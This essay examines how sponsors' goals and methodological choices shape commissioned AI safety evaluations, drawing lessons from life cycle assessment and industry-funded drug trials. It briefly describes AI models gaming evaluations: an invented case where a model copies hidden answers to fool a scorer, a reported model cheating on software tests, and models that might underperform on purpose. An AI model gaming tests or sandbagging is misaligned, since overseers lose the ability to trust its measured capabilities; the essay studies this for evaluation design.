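# Disclosure of Sponsors' Goals and Assumptions in Commissioned AI Safety Evaluations

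## Commissioned safety evaluations and what outsiders need to run them again

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or whether it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these evaluations before they release a model, and they invite outside organisations to run others. The results affect whether a company releases the model, when, and with what safeguards. The company therefore has a financial interest in the results of evaluations it often commissions itself, and it controls the access anyone else would need to check them.

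One proposed remedy is for sponsors to disclose an evaluation's purpose and the debatable choices its result depends on. Researchers who would have chosen differently could then rerun it their own way. Part of the appeal is that this can work even when everyone involved has a stake in the result. However, outsiders need something they can rerun, and someone has to want to rerun it.

### From a dangerous task to a score

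Evaluators can seldom test a danger directly, because that would mean letting a model attempt real harm, so they write proxy tasks that call for similar skills in a safe setting. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies, uses "capture the flag" challenges for hacking, in which the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also describes question sets whose answers a second language model grades against experts' rubrics, and sessions in which specialists probe the model by hand. It also describes uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

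A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators run it inside software called a harness, which supplies tools, memory, retries and instructions for working through long tasks. They also try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, by varying prompts and settings, training it further on similar tasks, or finding ways round its safeguards. Nobody knows when elicitation is complete. AISI concedes that it is a long way from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor would.

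Each attempt leaves a run record, which is a log of the model's actions, output and score. The evaluator computes a result from these records, and the developer may compare it with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. The public usually sees the result in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that system cards can give little detail on how the evaluators reached their results.

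At every stage of an evaluation, someone makes methodological choices, which are decisions about tasks, settings, scoring or analysis that could reasonably have been made differently and that can change the result. Examples include how many tries the model gets and whether a refusal counts as a failure. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which choices produced it.

### Who orders, who pays and who performs

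The sponsor of an evaluation is the party that orders it, sets its question, or supplies the money or model access it depends on. A commissioned evaluation is one carried out at a sponsor's request, with or without a fee. Both definitions are deliberately broad because, in AI, the fee is often the least important thing the sponsor provides.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) divides testers into first-party developers, second-party contractors and third-party evaluators, and values the last group for having no commercial or contractual ties to developers. People in the field use "third-party evaluator" more loosely, for any outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices, and some of these organisations take the developer's money. Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. According to its *Our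 Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and, apart from these contracts, takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced AI systems can do, relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It acknowledges, however, that it uses significant free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. According to NPR, METR disclosed in a report that its work with unreleased models and its free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

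Before release, a model exists only on its developer's computers, so a donor's money can't get an evaluator access to it. Serious testing also requires more than the public version. AISI asks for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and only the developer can supply it. The developer also sets the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four days. The developer may also have a say over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's (2026) post on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information.

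Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that when a company opts in to an outside evaluation, or commissions and pays for one, it largely decides what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the same point in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, where he argues that the evaluators' own standard on independence cannot deal with the influence of future access on present work. Such incentives are hard to document, because an evaluator who quietly leaves out an awkward question creates no payment or contract clause to declare.

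Researchers who have no arrangement with a developer still depend on it for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that those who probe models uninvited risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, or legal protection, for independent evaluation in the public interest.

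### Goals, choices and money

"Disclosure" can mean several things in this setting, and a sponsor can make one kind while withholding the others.

A sponsor can disclose its goal by stating which decision the evaluation is meant to inform, who the result is for, and why it wants the evaluation done. But a company may say that it ordered a test to decide on safeguards when it mainly wanted a reassuring paragraph for its system card, and no disclosure form can ensure that it admits this. A stated goal is still useful because readers can check whether the evaluation's method suits it.

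A commissioned evaluation can disclose its methodological choices, which a researcher needs to do any part of the work differently. It can also disclose financial interests: who paid, who holds shares, and what other business the parties do together. Journals and professional bodies have long experience with financial disclosure, and it is probably what most people think of first. Knowing that the sponsor stands to gain from a low score gives a reader a reason to examine the score more closely, but it doesn't show where to look or how to compute another score.

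### The argument of *Declare and Justify*

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, makes the fullest argument for disclosing choices in AI evaluations. It starts from the way developers reason. A developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks for them, and tries to get the model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back. If the model fails, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. That inference goes well beyond the test result and holds only under certain assumptions.

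For an existing model, they name three assumptions. The first is that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could do harm. The second is that the proxy tasks are valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy could not succeed at the real task by some other route. The third is that the elicitation was adequate, so that a low score reflects the model's limits rather than the evaluators' lack of effort or skill.

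Developers also try to see danger coming in models they have not yet built, by watching for precursor capabilities that should show up before the dangerous ones. Here Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions:

- the evaluators have considered every threat relevant to the next models;
- the proxy tasks are good measures of the precursors;
- the precursors are necessary for the dangerous capability;
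- the evaluators have drawn the precursors out adequately;
- the gap in computing power between precursor and danger is large enough to catch the one before the other arrives;
- somebody is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing power;
- forecasts built on all this are accurate.

They do not think developers can defend most of these assumptions today. For misuse by people, they think the three assumptions about existing models may be justifiable, because evaluators can hope to understand the threats as well as the malicious actors do. For a model that acts on its own, they see no clear way to justify assuming full elicitation or valid proxies, because the model might find routes that no human would think of, or might underperform on purpose.

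Under one proposal, regulation that relies on evaluations would require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, except where publication would itself be dangerous, for example by alerting malicious actors to a new threat. Third-party experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the developer offered none or the experts found them inadequate.

The logic here is hard to fault. A very capable model can score low if the elicitation was poor, so a safety argument that doesn't address elicitation is incomplete. Barnett and Thiergart also sensibly place the burden on the developer, by counting undefended assumptions against the developer's case.

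They assume a reviewer who can judge whether a justification is inadequate. That reviewer needs expertise, enough access to test the claim, and no strong reason to let it pass. The paper assigns this work to "third-party experts" but does not say who chooses them, who pays them or what they get to see. Many people with the right expertise work for evaluators whose access depends on the developer. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes effective challenge a separate duty from substantiating a claim, and warns against treating a completed documentation checklist as enough. Both points seem right. Where no law requires development to stop, a developer can declare its assumptions, hear no objection, and carry on as before.

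### Recalculation, repetition and redesign

An outsider who wants to object can rerun an evaluation in more than one way, and each way has quite different requirements.

Recalculation requires the fewest resources. The outsider reanalyses the existing run records using different analytical choices, which takes only an ordinary computer and the records, or a sufficiently detailed breakdown of the results. It needs no access to the model, so a developer who has released the records can no longer prevent it. However, the records cover only what the model did under the original settings, so recalculation cannot show what the model would have done with a larger budget or better tools.

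An outsider can fill that gap by testing the same model again with a changed setting, such as the tools, budget or prompts. This requires the tasks, the harness, money for computing and the same version of the model. Getting the same version is a real obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists model updates in the middle of an evaluation that invalidate earlier results, and providers that swap in weaker models without notice when their servers are overloaded. If the second test gives a different score, the outsider has to rule out a change in the model as the cause. The tasks can also be hard to get, because the evaluator may be reluctant to share them. AISI wants to avoid revealing its full testing methodology even to the companies it works with, and tasks lose much of their value as tests once they are in a model's training data.

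Developers have promised little to help outsiders replicate their safety evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% on third-party replication because OpenAI commits to working with outsiders only where it deems this necessary and does not explicitly commit to having its evaluations replicated.

Redesign departs furthest from the original evaluation, because the outsider builds a new one to answer a question the sponsor did not ask. This requires funds, some form of access to the model, and freedom to choose the question, which a contract or an access agreement may not allow. Disclosure helps least here, since a clear statement of the sponsor's goal can show an outsider which question is missing, but the outsider must find nearly everything else independently.

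### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer asks an outside evaluator whether a new model can break into a simulated company network without human help. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards before release if the success rate is 40% or more. The evaluator makes 100 attempts. The model breaks in cleanly in 30, refuses to try in 18, and tries and fails in 40. In the other 12 it cheats the scorer, for example by copying the hidden answer out of the test software without entering the network.

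The evaluator has to decide how to treat refusals and cheating runs. They can count either as a failure or exclude it from the calculation, and they can also count a cheating run as a success.

| The 12 cheating runs | Refusals count as failures | Refusals drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30 of 100 = 30% | 30 of 82 = 37% |
| Drop out | 30 of 88 = 34% | 30 of 70 = 43% |
| Count as successes | 42 of 100 = 42% | 42 of 82 = 51% |

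Three of the six scores are below the threshold and three are above it. The model did the same things in every cell, so the whole spread of 21 percentage points comes from how the results were counted. Spreads in real evaluations can be far wider. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

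Each of these rules suits a goal that a sponsor might have. If the developer wants to know what members of the public could do with the product as released, 30% is a reasonable figure. A refusal protects the public about as well as incompetence does, provided users cannot easily get around it, and a model that fools a scorer has not broken into a network. If the developer wants to compare the model's skill with that of its predecessor, it may prefer to count only honest attempts, which gives 43%. This assumes that the tasks the model refused or cheated on were no harder than the rest. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, 43% is too high. If the developer is worried that someone will steal the model, it has reason to use 51%, because a thief can train the refusals away and tampering with test software is itself a sign of some skill at gaining unauthorized access.

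A sponsor that wants to avoid the cost of stronger safeguards has a reason to prefer the first goal. It may also hold that goal sincerely, and an outsider cannot tell from the score whether it does. Preregistration helps a little. AISI, for example, writes down its methods, scoring protocols and the expected form of its results before it starts work on a model. A sponsor that fixed its goal and counting rule this way could not choose them to fit the score.

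How much an outsider can find out depends on what the system card contains. A card that reports only "30%, below the threshold" is useless for this purpose. If the card also includes the counting rule, the outsider can object to the rule but can't compute what another rule would give. With the four counts, the outsider can fill in the whole table in about a minute and see that the verdict depends on the rule. With the full run records, the outsider can also dispute the labels. If 10 of the 12 cheating runs turned out to be legitimate ways into the network, even the strictest rule would give 40 of 100 and reach the threshold.

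Readers can also check the result against the developer's stated goal. If the developer had said the test was meant to gauge the harm from a stolen model, readers could see that the 30% result doesn't measure that. A declaration of financial interest would not change any cell in the table. Barnett and Thiergart's list of ten assumptions, which they say is not exhaustive, would not be enough either. Their assumption about elicitation covers the treatment of refusals, but none of the ten plainly covers how cheating runs are scored. With refusals dropped, that scoring choice alone moves the result from 37% to 51%.

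Recalculating the score cannot show what would have happened in the 18 refused attempts, and dropping them assumes that they would have gone like the others. An outsider could find out by repeating those 18 with the tasks, the harness and a helpful-only version of the same model. Only the developer has that version, so the outsider would need the developer's cooperation. If the other 82 results stand and cheating counts as failure, the score would be between 30% and 48%, and ten clean successes among the 18 would bring it to the threshold.

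Someone might also doubt that a lone model attacking a simulated network is the right test, and want to know instead whether people with little training get further with the model's help than with a search engine. The 100 run records can't be used to answer that question. An outsider would have to recruit participants, write new tasks and get access to the model on the developer's terms.

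## Life cycle assessment, where the goal of a study must be stated

Life cycle assessment is a method for estimating a product's environmental effects, from extracting its raw materials to disposing of it. The assessor adds up the materials and energy used and the emissions and waste produced at each stage, then converts the totals into effects such as climate change or acidification. The field's international standards have long required a study to state its goal, and outsiders have long recalculated published studies in bulk under common assumptions. People now propose both practices for AI evaluations.

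According to Green Building Advisor's *Are Life-Cycle Assessments Worth the (Recycled) Paper They’re Printed On?*, in 1969 Coca-Cola sponsored what people now regard as the first life cycle assessment, to find out which packaging was best for the environment. The company never made it public. Many commissioned assessments still inform internal decisions like this. Simon Hann, an assessor at the consultancy Eunomia, describes quick screening studies for clients who want to know which of two materials to use.

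Other assessments are used in public argument. Alison Keane, who heads an American trade group for makers of flexible packaging, relies on them to defend pouches and plastic bags. She admits that people discount an industry's own studies because the industry chooses the inputs, but denies that it can get whatever answer it likes. Clarissa Morawski, who runs Reloop, a nonprofit that advises companies and governments on sustainability, disagrees and thinks an industry can mostly get the answer it wants.

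### What ISO 14040 and 14044 require

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization, both in 2006 editions, govern life cycle assessment. ISO 14040 sets out the principles and ISO 14044 the detailed requirements. An assessment begins with its goal and scope, followed by an inventory of inputs and outputs, a calculation of their effects, and an interpretation.

The goal statement has four parts: the intended application, the reasons for doing the study, the intended audience, and whether the sponsor means to use the results to claim publicly that one product is better than, or as good as, a competing one. The report must also name the party that commissioned the study.

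The scope includes a functional unit, which is the amount of service that each product being compared has to provide. If the unit is "serving 1,000 hot drinks", an assessor can compare one ceramic mug with 1,000 disposable cups. The scope also includes a system boundary, which defines the processes to be counted. A "cradle to gate" study stops when the product leaves the factory, and a "cradle to grave" study continues to disposal. The right boundary depends on the goal. A manufacturer choosing between two ways of making the same plastic can reasonably stop at the factory gate, but a manufacturer telling cafés which cup to buy needs to include use and disposal.

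ISO 14044 also gives the audience a right to see the reasoning. A sponsor that communicates results to anyone besides the assessor, even on a label or in conversation, must prepare a "third-party report" and make it available to everyone who received the claim. The sponsor doesn't have to publish the report, and it may black out sensitive figures, move them to a confidential annex, or share the report under a nondisclosure agreement. But nothing in the standard lets it withhold the whole report as confidential. A nondisclosure agreement weakens the right considerably, since a reader who signs one may be able to check the figures without being free to publish different ones.

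For a study meant to support a public comparison, the standard also requires a critical review by a panel of three independent experts, so whether a study gets this review depends largely on what the sponsor intends. A company could order separate, non-comparative studies of two products, have neither reviewed, and then advertise that one product beats the other. That would breach the standard, but in practice sponsors mostly convene panels only for openly comparative studies.

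Environmental product declarations, which are standardised summaries of a product's assessment, leave a similar gap. Many of the bodies that run declaration schemes don't routinely share the underlying report, so perhaps only two people outside the company ever examine the calculations. The standards also bind only those who claim to follow them. A sponsor can't claim to conform in part, but if it makes no claim, it can keep the report private and skip the panel.

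### How one choice can reverse a comparison

In *Life cycle assessment, quo vadis?*, Brandão, Busch and Kendall (2023) surveyed 124 practitioners recruited through a mailing list. More than 90% agreed that results for similar systems differ because assessors use different data and make inconsistent methodological choices. Over 70% worried that companies could exploit these differences to make misleading environmental claims (greenwashing). Respondents ranked the treatment of co-products as the choice that most affects results.

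Many processes yield several co-products, and the assessor has to decide how much of the pollution to assign to each. In an invented example, a mill crushes seeds into 40 kg of oil and 60 kg of animal feed and emits 100 kg of carbon dioxide. If the assessor divides the emissions by weight, the oil is assigned 40 kg, or 1 kg per kilogram of oil. If the assessor divides them by value, and oil sells for three times as much per kilogram as feed, the oil is assigned two thirds of the emissions, or about 1.7 kg per kilogram. Neither rule is wrong, but a rival oil that causes 1.3 kg of emissions per kilogram looks worse than the mill's oil under the first rule and better under the second.

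Official rules don't necessarily settle such disputes. Brandão and his co-authors report criticism that the European Commission's method for product footprints sets arbitrary boundaries and that its accounting rules favour the biofuels that are worst for the climate.

In published assessments of grocery bags, the ranking depends on the assumptions. In 2018 Denmark's environment ministry concluded that a shopper would have to use a conventional cotton bag at least 7,100 times before it matched the environmental performance of a thin plastic one. Hann thought many of the ministry's assumptions were wrong or out of date, and got 200 uses after changing some of them. A cotton bag used 1,000 times would be worse than plastic by the ministry's figure but better by Hann's.

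The boundary probably matters here too. Assessments almost always leave out plastic that ends up in the sea, because there is no known way to measure the harm a kilogram of it does there. This omission favours plastic, which is light and takes little carbon to produce but is hard to recycle. Nobody knows how far a wider boundary would move the break-even point.

In 2007 a Dutch research organisation compared cups for a foundation called Benelux Disposables and found that reusable ceramic mugs were the most polluting option in seven of ten categories. Green Building Advisor reports that reuse came out much better in 2014, when researchers at Ohio State University did a similar study with corrected cup sizes and more modern dishwashers. The researchers did not need the foundation's permission, because anyone can buy a mug and look up how much water a dishwasher uses.

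### How often studies state their goals

A review of research on the bioeconomy, which makes products from biological rather than fossil materials, gives some idea of how well assessors comply. The reviewers searched three databases for assessments published between January 2006 and June 2021 and found 2,420 documents after removing duplicates. Excluding work on bioenergy, books, review articles and conference papers left 201. They read these in full and compared each of the 83 that met their criteria with the requirements of ISO 14044.

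The reviewers' main finding is that more than 85% of the studies lacked the required goal statement and description of the product's function. In the detailed counts, 96% lacked a complete goal statement and 82% did not clearly define both the function and the functional unit. Only 3 of the 83 studies had all four parts of the goal statement. Another 7 gave a reason and an application, 48 described a research aim instead, 17 had no discernible purpose, and 8 did not mention a goal. Fifteen studies clearly defined both the function and the functional unit. In 32 studies, the reviewers could not even infer whose perspective the assessment took.

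These were journal articles, and many came from publicly funded research that nobody had commissioned in the ordinary sense, so the figures don't show how companies' own reports would fare. A study can also have good numbers without a goal statement. The reviewers acknowledge that journals' space limits may have kept competent assessors from describing their work properly, but that seems a weak excuse for omitting a goal statement, which takes four sentences.

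It is more likely that nobody enforced the requirement to state a goal. Most of the practitioners who answered Brandão and colleagues believed that their studies complied with the ISO standards, and journals evidently published papers that did not comply. AI reporting templates that ask for a goal will have the same weakness unless someone returns reports that leave it blank.

### The harmonisation of electricity studies

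By about 2010, researchers had published thousands of assessments of ways to generate electricity, and their estimates for a single technology could differ by a factor of fifty or more. The US Department of Energy funded a project at its National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) to recalculate these estimates under common assumptions, a procedure the laboratory called harmonisation. According to *Background and Reflections on the Life Cycle Assessment Harmonization Project*, the laboratory wanted to understand the range of published results, reduce the variation caused by inconsistent methods, and clarify the central estimates.

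NREL's *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Electricity Generation* (2013) describes how analysts began with more than 2,100 studies, which several experts screened in three rounds for quality, relevance and transparency. Fewer than 15% passed. The analysts then adjusted the estimates from the remaining studies in two stages. For each technology, they first applied the same system boundary, set of greenhouse gases and factors for converting those gases into carbon dioxide equivalents. They then applied the same technical values, such as plant lifetime and capacity factor, which is the electricity a plant generates as a share of the most it could generate.

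The second stage is mostly simple arithmetic. Suppose a study estimates that a wind farm emits 18 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, assuming a capacity factor of 20%. Nearly all the emissions come from making and erecting the turbines, so the total hardly depends on how much electricity the farm generates. At a capacity factor of 30%, the farm generates 50% more electricity, and the estimate falls to 18 × 20/30, or 12 grams. An outsider can make this adjustment without help from the wind farm's owner, provided the study reports the capacity factor it used.

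Published wind studies had used capacity factors from 11% to 71%. NREL's *Wind LCA Harmonization* reports that just setting them to 30% on land and 40% offshore cut the range of estimates by 42%. *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Utility-Scale Wind Power* (Dolan and Heath, 2012) gives the full results for wind, and *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Nuclear Electricity Generation* (Warner and Heath, 2012) gives those for the light water reactor, the most common type of nuclear plant. The emissions figures below are in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates.

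| | Wind | Nuclear (light water reactors) |
|---|---|---|
| References found | about 240 | 274 |
| References used | 49 | 27 |
| Estimates | 126 | 99 |
| Median, before and after | 12 → 11 | 13 → 12 |
| Lowest to highest, before | 1.7 to 81 | 3.1 to 220 |
| Lowest to highest, after | 3.0 to 45 | 3.7 to 110 |
| Change in full range | −47% | −50% |
| Interquartile range, before and after | 12 → 10 (−14%) | 23 → 17 (−26%) |

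NREL found that harmonisation reduced variability by 25% to 70% across the technologies it had finished harmonising by 2013, and typically moved the median by 20% or less. Coal still emitted about 20 times as much as solar, wind or nuclear power.

The reduction in the full range overstates the effect of the common assumptions. For both wind and nuclear, they pulled in the extreme estimates but had a much smaller effect on the middle half. Applying them did show which criticisms of the studies mattered to the results. For nuclear power, assuming a 40-year life for every plant cut the range by 44%, while adding missing stages such as decommissioning made no visible difference.

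Warner and Heath are frank about their method's limits. They used the published estimates without auditing them. Where a paper omitted a detail they needed, they tried to get it from the authors, "with limited success". They could not fully adjust for uranium ore grade, enrichment method or the supply chain's energy mix, all of which can affect the estimates. They also warn that the harmonised range may not contain the true value. Some studies left out parts of the supply chain, so the higher estimates may be nearer the truth.

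The re-analysts also made debatable choices. Warner and Heath excluded studies that estimate emissions from average emissions per unit of money spent, because earlier work had found that this method gives inaccurately high results. They may well have been right, but the exclusion removes high estimates for nuclear power, and someone who trusts the method would object. The department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which presumably likes to see wind and solar do well, funded the project. The medians hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring. Anyone still suspicious can try other assumptions, because OpenEI's *Life Cycle Emissions Factors for Electricity Generation Technologies* (2021) makes the compiled estimates public.

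### Why the recalculation was possible, and what carries over to AI

The analysts could make all of these adjustments without a goal statement. To treat every study alike, they needed a numerical result, a unit into which they could convert every study, and the values the assessor had assumed. The nuclear pool included assessments from Vattenfall and Axpo, power companies that own nuclear plants, and neither could prevent the recalculation once it had published its figures. A sponsor could still keep an unwelcome assessment private, as Coca-Cola did with its first one, and analysts could not harmonise results they did not have.

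Even in this well-studied field, *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Trough and Tower Concentrating Solar Power* could use only 10 of the 125 references it began with on concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat. Papers failed for reasons that included age and irrelevance, so poor reporting explains only part of the loss, but that part is avoidable. Warner and Heath, for example, had to discard estimates that appeared only in a graph.

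The lesson is fairly easy to apply to AI evaluations, since outcome counts and a scoring rule take up little space in a system card, and outsiders can keep using them after the developer withdraws the model. Recording details promptly matters more for AI models than for power plants. An analyst in 2012 could still use a reactor study from the 1990s, because similar reactors were still running, and could look elsewhere for details the study left out. If an evaluator doesn't save a model's run records and the model is then withdrawn, outsiders have no other source for the missing details.

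Other parts of the practice transfer less well to AI evaluations. NREL could change a wind farm's capacity factor on paper because a known formula connects it to emissions per kilowatt-hour. No such formula links a model's score to its computing budget or harness, so an outsider who wants to change either has to repeat the test while the model still exists. NREL could also compare dozens of estimates for each technology, from at least ten publications. A new AI model may have one outside evaluation of a particular danger, done in a week. An outsider can test how sensitive that result is to its assumptions, but can't learn from it what other evaluators would have assumed.

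Life cycle assessors face a milder version of this problem with technologies that are still in development. *Controversy and consensus* (Woods-Robinson, Abeynayaka and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops about how to assess such technologies, and found people at a conference almost evenly split on all six questions put to them, including whether the field needs more standards. No ISO guidance covers how to compare a technology in the laboratory with one already on the market, and the result depends heavily on which established product the assessor picks and how much improvement they assume for the new one. If an assessor waits for better data, the design may be fixed before anyone knows its effects.

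They did agree that an early assessment should state its purpose, its limits and the decision it is meant to inform, and should make its conclusions conditional on named assumptions. AI evaluators could adopt this practice immediately. For example, they could report that "the model failed 70% of these tasks with this harness and this budget", which stays true after the next update, rather than "the model cannot do this", which a better harness might disprove.

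## Drug trials paid for by manufacturers

Life cycle assessors disagree about whether an industry can get the answer it wants from a study it pays for, and they have little evidence to settle the question. Medicine has much more evidence, because researchers have compared thousands of trials sponsored by drug and medical device makers with trials that had other sponsors. Journals, lawmakers and companies have tried several ways of dealing with the difference in results.

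In a typical drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparator, such as another drug or a placebo, and compare the groups' outcomes. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, report that the drug and device industry funds six times as many trials in the United States as the federal government does. They add that sponsors commonly use publication agreements to limit the independence of academic authors. Some AI developers similarly reserve the right to approve what their outside testers publish.

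### How often sponsored trials favour the sponsor

The best summary of the evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. They gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

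The reviewers expressed each comparison as a risk ratio. A ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 27% more common among industry-sponsored studies than among other studies.

| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Papers | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Harms results favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
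| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The estimate for harms is inconclusive because its confidence interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3.

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent trials favour the drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials do. If sponsorship alone accounts for the extra 14, roughly one in five favourable sponsored results would not have favoured the drug with independent funding, and the reader can't tell which ones.

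Sponsorship may not explain all of the difference between industry-funded trials and others. A company may drop its weak drugs early and pay for large trials only of those it expects to work. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) suggests that a public funder may prefer to fund trials whose outcome is uncertain. Industry-funded studies also don't always report larger benefits. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits where industry had not paid. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies favoured the statin in their conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others, although chance could explain that gap.

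Lundh and his colleagues also examined whether the quality of the trials was the cause. Standard "risk of bias" assessments cover, among other things, whether researchers assigned patients at random, whether patients and doctors knew who got which treatment, how many patients dropped out, and whether any outcomes went unreported. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these points, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of the treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard assessments cannot explain. Lisa Bero, one of the five reviewers, told the University of Sydney (2017) that the field had no validated way to detect such subtle biases.

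### How a trial can favour its sponsor without a false statement

Most risk-of-bias checks assess whether a trial answered its question properly, but a sponsor can do much to shape the findings just by choosing the question. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the review listed several ways sponsors can influence a study, from framing the question to putting "spin" on the conclusions.

Suppose a company has a new painkiller, and a cheap one already works well. If the trial's comparator is a placebo, the trial will probably show, correctly, that the new drug relieves pain. But that result doesn't help a doctor decide whether to switch patients from the old drug.

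A company that tests its new drug against an older one can choose the older drug's dose. Too low a dose makes the older drug look ineffective, while too high a dose causes more side effects and makes the new drug look mild by comparison. The published article can state both drugs' doses accurately, and only a reader who knows the older drug's usual dose will notice the problem.

Researchers can choose among many outcomes, such as pain, sleep, mood and days off work. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that works no better than its comparator has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better on any one outcome. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance that it appears significantly better on at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Real outcomes are usually correlated, which lowers the figure, but a researcher who picks the main outcome after seeing the data still has a good chance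 of finding a favourable result to report.

Finally, the sponsor may decide what to publish. If it runs ten trials and publishes only the three that came out well, every sentence in those articles can be correct, but a doctor who reads them all will still have the wrong idea of the drug.

All of this can happen without bad faith, because someone who believes in a drug will naturally think that the outcome it did well on is the one that matters.

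### Naming the funder

One remedy is to tell readers who paid for a trial so that they can take it into account. Journals now commonly ask for this information, but TranspariMED (2017), summarising the Cochrane review, reported that medical journals often fail to enforce the requirement to disclose a sponsor's role in designing, conducting and publishing a study. Authors do not always declare the payments they receive from companies either. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* identified 116 authors with relevant company payments, of whom 89 had declared all of them, 12 some and 15 none.

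Funding disclosures, where they appear, can affect how doctors read a trial. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) presented 503 specialists in internal medicine with abstracts of invented trials of invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the abstract disclosed about its funding. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on the *New England Journal of Medicine* website, puts the number of doctors at 269, presumably those who replied.

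The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones. But they were less inclined to consider a trial rigorous, trust it or prescribe the drug it tested if a drug company had paid for it, and they had most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down high-quality and low-quality industry trials by similar amounts. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funding (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). The doctors knew that the trials were not real and that the study was about funding disclosure, so they may have been more sceptical than they would be in the clinic.

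The doctors' judgement looks quite sensible in light of the Cochrane review published five years later. If the usual signs of rigour do not reveal the bias, it is reasonable to discount sponsored trials even when they look rigorous. But the funder's name does not show which trials are slanted, so doctors discount the fair ones just as much.

Other experiments found a smaller effect or none. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised study of general practitioners, found no evidence that such disclosures had a large impact on their confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of an invented antipsychotic, and disclosing industry funding had no detectable effect on how reliable or relevant they found the trial. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug representatives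 or took company money found the trial more credible.

Disclosure may also change the behavior of the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments with advisers whose interests conflicted with those of the people they advised. Disclosing the conflict could make their advice more biased, and the people receiving it generally did not discount it enough. The paper suggests that advisers may feel morally free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, and that they may exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further experiments and again found that disclosure could lead to more biased advice.

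Real advisers usually have reputations to protect, which might restrain them. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputations to an experiment in which agents told clients about the values of jars of coins and stood to gain if a client overvalued one. They still warn that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest it may be unnecessary where agents compete for clients.

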